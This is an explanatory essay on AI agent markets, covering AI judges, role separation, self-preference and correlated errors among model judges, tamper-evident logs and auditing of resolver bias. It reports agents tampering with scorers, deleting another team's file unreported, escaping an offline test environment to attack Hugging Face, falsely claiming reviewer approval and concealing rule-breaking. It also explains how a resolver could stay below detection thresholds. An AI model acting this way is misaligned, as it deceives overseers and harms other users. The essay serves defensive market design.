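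An AI employer's promise to pay $50 for good work isn't a derivative, and ordinary contract law governs it. When payment depends on the employer's satisfaction, US courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied or, if the work doesn't allow that test, whether the employer was honestly dissatisfied. An employer who prevents the worker from finishing usually can't refuse to pay because the work is unfinished. But a worker who sues for $50 may spend more in filing fees and time than they could recover, and they need the name and address of someone to sue, which an agent's registration on RentAHuman may not reveal.

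## Separating the roles when AI agents are deployed

Few people will sue over a $50 job, so the law does little to stop an AI employer from judging the work it pays for. The people who run a market for AI agents can instead decide in advance what each agent can do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose such a market in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialized agents that hire one another. Under their proposal, these agents would trade in a controlled market that connects to the outside world only through monitored channels.

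### The judge inside the contract

When one agent hires another under this plan, a smart contract records the price and the limits on the job, such as how much computing power the worker may use and which data it may not open. A simple program can check the computing limit but can't assess the quality of a financial report. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add an AI judge, which receives the work and the terms and returns a pass or a fail. The smart contract pays the worker only if the work passes.

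A footnote adds that the judges must come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance tests. This leaves open who picks the judge for each job. Suppose there are ten approved judges, and the hiring agent has noticed that one fails 30% of good work while the others fail 10%. On $50 jobs, always choosing the strict judge saves the agent an average of $10 each time. The strict judge may be honest, but judges who want business now have a reason to become stricter, or more lenient if the worker chooses instead.

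The platform could pick a judge at random from a list after the worker submits the work. Someone would still have to decide who belongs on the list, and the platform is a poor choice if it also runs agents in the market. A judge from an independent company might also use the same model as the worker, so the judge's independence depends on the model as well as the company.

### Aligning the market's rules

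Safety work usually tries to make the agents themselves behave well. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that the market's rules need aligning too, because agents learn what the rules reward. For example, an exchange that handles orders as they arrive rewards traders for being a few milliseconds faster than others. If it matches orders in batches instead, speed matters much less, even though the traders are just as greedy. Similarly, a market that lets resolvers trade on the contracts they resolve rewards self-serving rulings.

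Inverso and colleagues want designers to write a market's rules in a formal language, so that they can prove what the rules allow. A simulation can only sample some of the ways that trading might go, while a proof can cover all of them. A ban on conflicts of interest suits this approach. For each contract, the rule could be:

the owners of the writer's, resolver's and traders' accounts must all be different.

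A program can check this before it accepts an order or a ruling, and a proof can show that no sequence of orders bypasses the check. The proof can't show that the rulings are fair, or that the recorded owners are the real ones.

### Who may do what

The platform can enforce the ban through credentials, the keys or passwords that let an account act:

| Credentials | Create a contract | Trade on it | Declare the outcome | See traders' positions |
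|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trader | No | Yes | No | Its own, and any the platform publishes |
| Resolver | No | No | Yes, after the deadline | No |
| Human appeal panel | No | No | Can overturn a ruling | No |
| Auditor | No | No | No | Yes |

The bans on trading matter most, because a resolver without a stake has little reason to cheat. Separating the writer from the resolver guards against bribes. A party with both roles could write vague terms and then sell the ruling. If the roles are separate, both parties would have to join the scheme.

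The platform should check an account's history as well as its current balance. Otherwise a resolver could pass the check by moving its shares to an ally's account just before ruling. The platform also needs to control who issues credentials, because an agent's owner who can issue them could let one agent write, resolve and trade on the same contract.

Chen and colleagues propose that each contract's terms specify, before trading starts, what counts as the event and which sources the resolver may use. They would change the market's own rules only between contracts, on a public schedule. After each ruling, traders would have a fixed period to challenge it before the market pays out.

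Traders also need to know whether the market's operator or its affiliates hold shares, so the platform should publish those positions as they change, but the resolver should not see them. An AI resolver can work from a file of evidence that leaves out positions and prices, provided it can't look them up elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues propose bonds for agents that take on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The overseer is also a judge, so this again raises the question of who appoints it. Better detection reduces the bond required. In the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two would cut the necessary bond from $5,000 to $1,000 for a resolver with no future income to lose.

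The final appeal should go to people who hold no shares and whom neither side chose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that capable agents might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with cases. An appeal fee that the winner gets back would discourage an agent from disputing everything.

### A written rule or a missing permission

An owner could instead give one agent all the credentials and tell it never to resolve a contract it has bet on. This is easier to set up, but it relies on the agent to obey, and the three agents on Manifold forgot their owner's rule against resolving markets.

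Test results from December 2026 suggest how much this reliance varies by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

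The last column below applies each model's rate to the 200 ambiguous rulings that an agent running 1,000 contracts might make:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Self-serving rulings in 200 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 126 |

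This is only an illustration, since an agent may be more or less honest about its own bets than about other tasks. The estimates are imprecise too. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But even at the lowest rate in the table, there is an 80% chance of at least one self-serving ruling in 200 rulings. An agent without permission to resolve contracts can't make such a ruling, whichever model it runs on, unless it breaks into the system.

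*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested written bans on cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with no ban, a short ban, or a long ban that listed forbidden actions and threatened failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% without a ban to 8.5% with the long ban. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted to other methods.

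In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang tested a technical control instead. He told five models to cheat, while a fixed policy outside the models checked each action they tried to take. The policy cut successful cheating by about 79%, compared with 74% for Kouremetis's strictest ban, and Dang's test was harder because his models had orders to cheat. This is only modest evidence for technical controls, since the tasks were different and Dang's company sells security products. It does show that such controls can work against an agent that is trying to get around the rules, when a written ban would be useless.

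Technical controls can also fail. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although they should have been isolated, as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. A platform therefore has to test whether its agents can do things it hasn't given them permission to do.

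The platform should also receive each ruling directly from the resolver. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions. In a small share of them, agents evaded oversight, in some cases by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If a trading agent relayed the resolver's rulings, it could invent one in the same way.

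### A second copy as judge

The cheapest way to fill the resolver's role is to run another copy of the trading agent's model with separate credentials. The copy owns no shares and can't see who does. But it may still favor the trader, because it prefers the trader's arguments or interprets the contract's terms as the trader does.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it second, the difference is two places.

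All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The figure ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, and removing the grading criteria barely changed it. Hiding the trader's name from the judge is unlikely to help much, because the judge may still prefer its own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges were more biased toward answers they recognized as their own, especially in programming.

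*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such findings. A model that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, so it will often choose its own wrong answer, but it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often. When the researchers allowed for this in earlier experiments, an average of 89.6% of models' apparent bias towards their own answers disappeared, and half the results were no longer statistically significant. They mostly tested older and smaller models.

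Random choices can't fully explain the medical results. They would tend to move every answer toward the middle of the ranking, which would help the Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom, but hurt Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked 1.89 on average. Opus still placed its own answers about one place higher than the other judges did. Doctors hadn't finished checking the answers, so some of these higher rankings may have been deserved.

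When the judge is a copy of the trader and agrees with it, the reason makes little difference to the people on the other side of the contract. The agent makes as much money from a judge that honestly reads vague terms the same way, which could happen on AgentBet, as it would from a biased ruling. The self-preference results matter most when the judge reads something the agent wrote, such as an argument in a dispute or the fake entry in an AI employer's contest.

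A judge from another developer should be less biased toward the agent's writing, but it may still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same questions. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those rates, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The three models together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

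Larger panels don't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of questions, the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Mixing very different models does more to reduce shared errors. In the study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

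These results also weaken the larger plan for agent markets. Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of protection, which work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the trader, judge and overseer all run on similar models, one misreading could get past all three. Appeals to a human are valuable partly because people make different mistakes than models do.

### Linking accounts and keeping records

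Permissions apply to accounts, so an owner with two accounts can still trade a contract with one and resolve it with the other. Tomašev and colleagues would tie the cryptographic identity of every agent, including those that other agents create, to a legally verified owner. They would also search for groups of accounts that pass money in a circle or fix prices together.

A shared source of money is stronger evidence of a common owner than similar trading, because two strangers who run the same model may buy the same shares within seconds of each other. Identity checks fail if the agent has rented someone else's identity.

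Investigators also need records that nobody can quietly rewrite. One method is to give each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Changing the fifth entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Anyone who has saved a later hash can detect the change, so the platform should regularly publish the latest hash where the agent's owner can't replace it.

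This doesn't stop someone from entering false information or leaving something out. To stop an owner from rerunning an AI judge until it gives the preferred answer, the software that runs the judge should write the log and record every run.

The log should also record what an agent did, not only its explanation. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to break the rules. Neither the models' answers to researchers' questions nor their written reasoning revealed every attempt (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

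### Comparing rulings with positions

With reliable records, an auditor can check whether a resolver's rulings tend to favor its owner's positions. Suppose an agent has decided 20 ambiguous contracts in which its owner secretly held shares, and 18 rulings favored the owner. If neutral judges would side with the owner half the time, the chance of 18 or more favorable rulings is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002.

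The three numbers in parentheses count the ways to get exactly 18, 19 and 20 favorable rulings.

However, half may be the wrong benchmark. Well-informed traders often hold the side that a neutral judge would choose, and the result depends heavily on how often this happens:

| How often neutral judges would favor the owner | Chance of 18 or more favorable rulings in 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.4% |
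| 70% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 21% |

An auditor can estimate the benchmark by asking people without positions to judge the cases again. These judges should see the terms and the evidence available at the time, but not the original ruling, the prices or anyone's bets. The auditor should also mix in cases from other resolvers so that the judges can't guess whom they are checking. A copy of the resolver's model would be a poor judge because it might repeat the resolver's mistakes. Nobody judged the disputes in the Barron's sample again this way.

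Suppose one neutral judge sides with the owner in ten of the 20 cases, compared with the agent's 18. The agent and the judge might disagree in ten cases, with the agent siding with the owner in nine of them. If the agent were as neutral as the judge, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of the agent siding with the owner in nine or more would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. This is much weaker evidence than a probability of 0.0002, because ten out of 20 is only an estimate of how often neutral judges would side with the owner. Having several people judge each case would make the estimate more precise.

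The auditor should compare the owner's profits with what neutral rulings would have paid, as well as counting rulings, because an agent could favor its owner only when the stakes are large. Suppose the owner has 1,000 shares in each of ten contracts and ten shares in each of another ten. If the agent ruled for its owner in all the large contracts and against it in all the small ones, the overall record of ten out of 20 would look unbiased. But if neutral rulings were like independent coin flips, the chance of the owner winning all ten large contracts would be one in 1,024.

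A suspicious result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, because a platform that tested 10,000 honest resolvers at a significance level of 0.0002 would expect to flag about two of them.

### How an agent could escape detection

The test needs many cases linked to one owner, so an owner can evade it by using hidden accounts. It also misses most resolvers with a moderate bias. A resolver that favors itself 70% of the time instead of 50% has only a 3.5% chance of doing so in at least 18 of 20 cases. To catch nine in ten such resolvers with the same low rate of false alarms, an auditor would need about 140 ambiguous cases from each one.

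An agent can also bet outside the platform. If it resolves a contract on a product launch, it could own stock in the company or bet on the launch through another exchange, and the platform's records would show neither. The platform can require owners to declare outside bets, which makes it easier to punish owners caught hiding them, but it has no direct way to find undeclared bets or secret payments from other traders.

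Agents that know how the test works can stay just below its threshold. A resolver that stops at 17 favorable rulings still gets seven more than the ten expected from neutral judging. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues would keep monitoring details secret from agents. But traders need a way to check that the monitoring is fair, so the platform could show the details to an outside auditor instead of publishing them.

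### What separation costs

Separating the roles slows payment. A two-day challenge period matters little for a contract on next month's election, but it would be a serious obstacle for agents that buy data from one another every few seconds. For small, frequent purchases, a platform could pay immediately and audit a random sample later, using a bond to cover any losses.

Bonds tie up money. At 5% interest, keeping $5,000 in a bond for a month costs about $20, and keeping $1,000 costs about $4. Human appeals can also be expensive. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on a case at $40 an hour, the appeal costs $40. This adds $8 to the cost of the average contract if a fifth of contracts are appealed, but only about 12 cents at Polymarket's dispute rate of 0.31%.

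Honest platforms may lose business to cheaper ones. Tomašev and colleagues recognize a similar problem with agents, since safety checks take time and computing power. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more. A certificate for platforms would help only if customers trusted it and cared enough about fair rulings to pay for them.

The loss of expertise may be harder to avoid. The people who best understand a contract often have a stake in it, and a neutral resolver may miss something they know. The platform can let them submit evidence and disclose their positions without letting them decide the outcome. This doesn't help when only one person can know the answer, as with Manifold's example of whether a date went well. That person can still write and resolve the contract, but should not trade on it.
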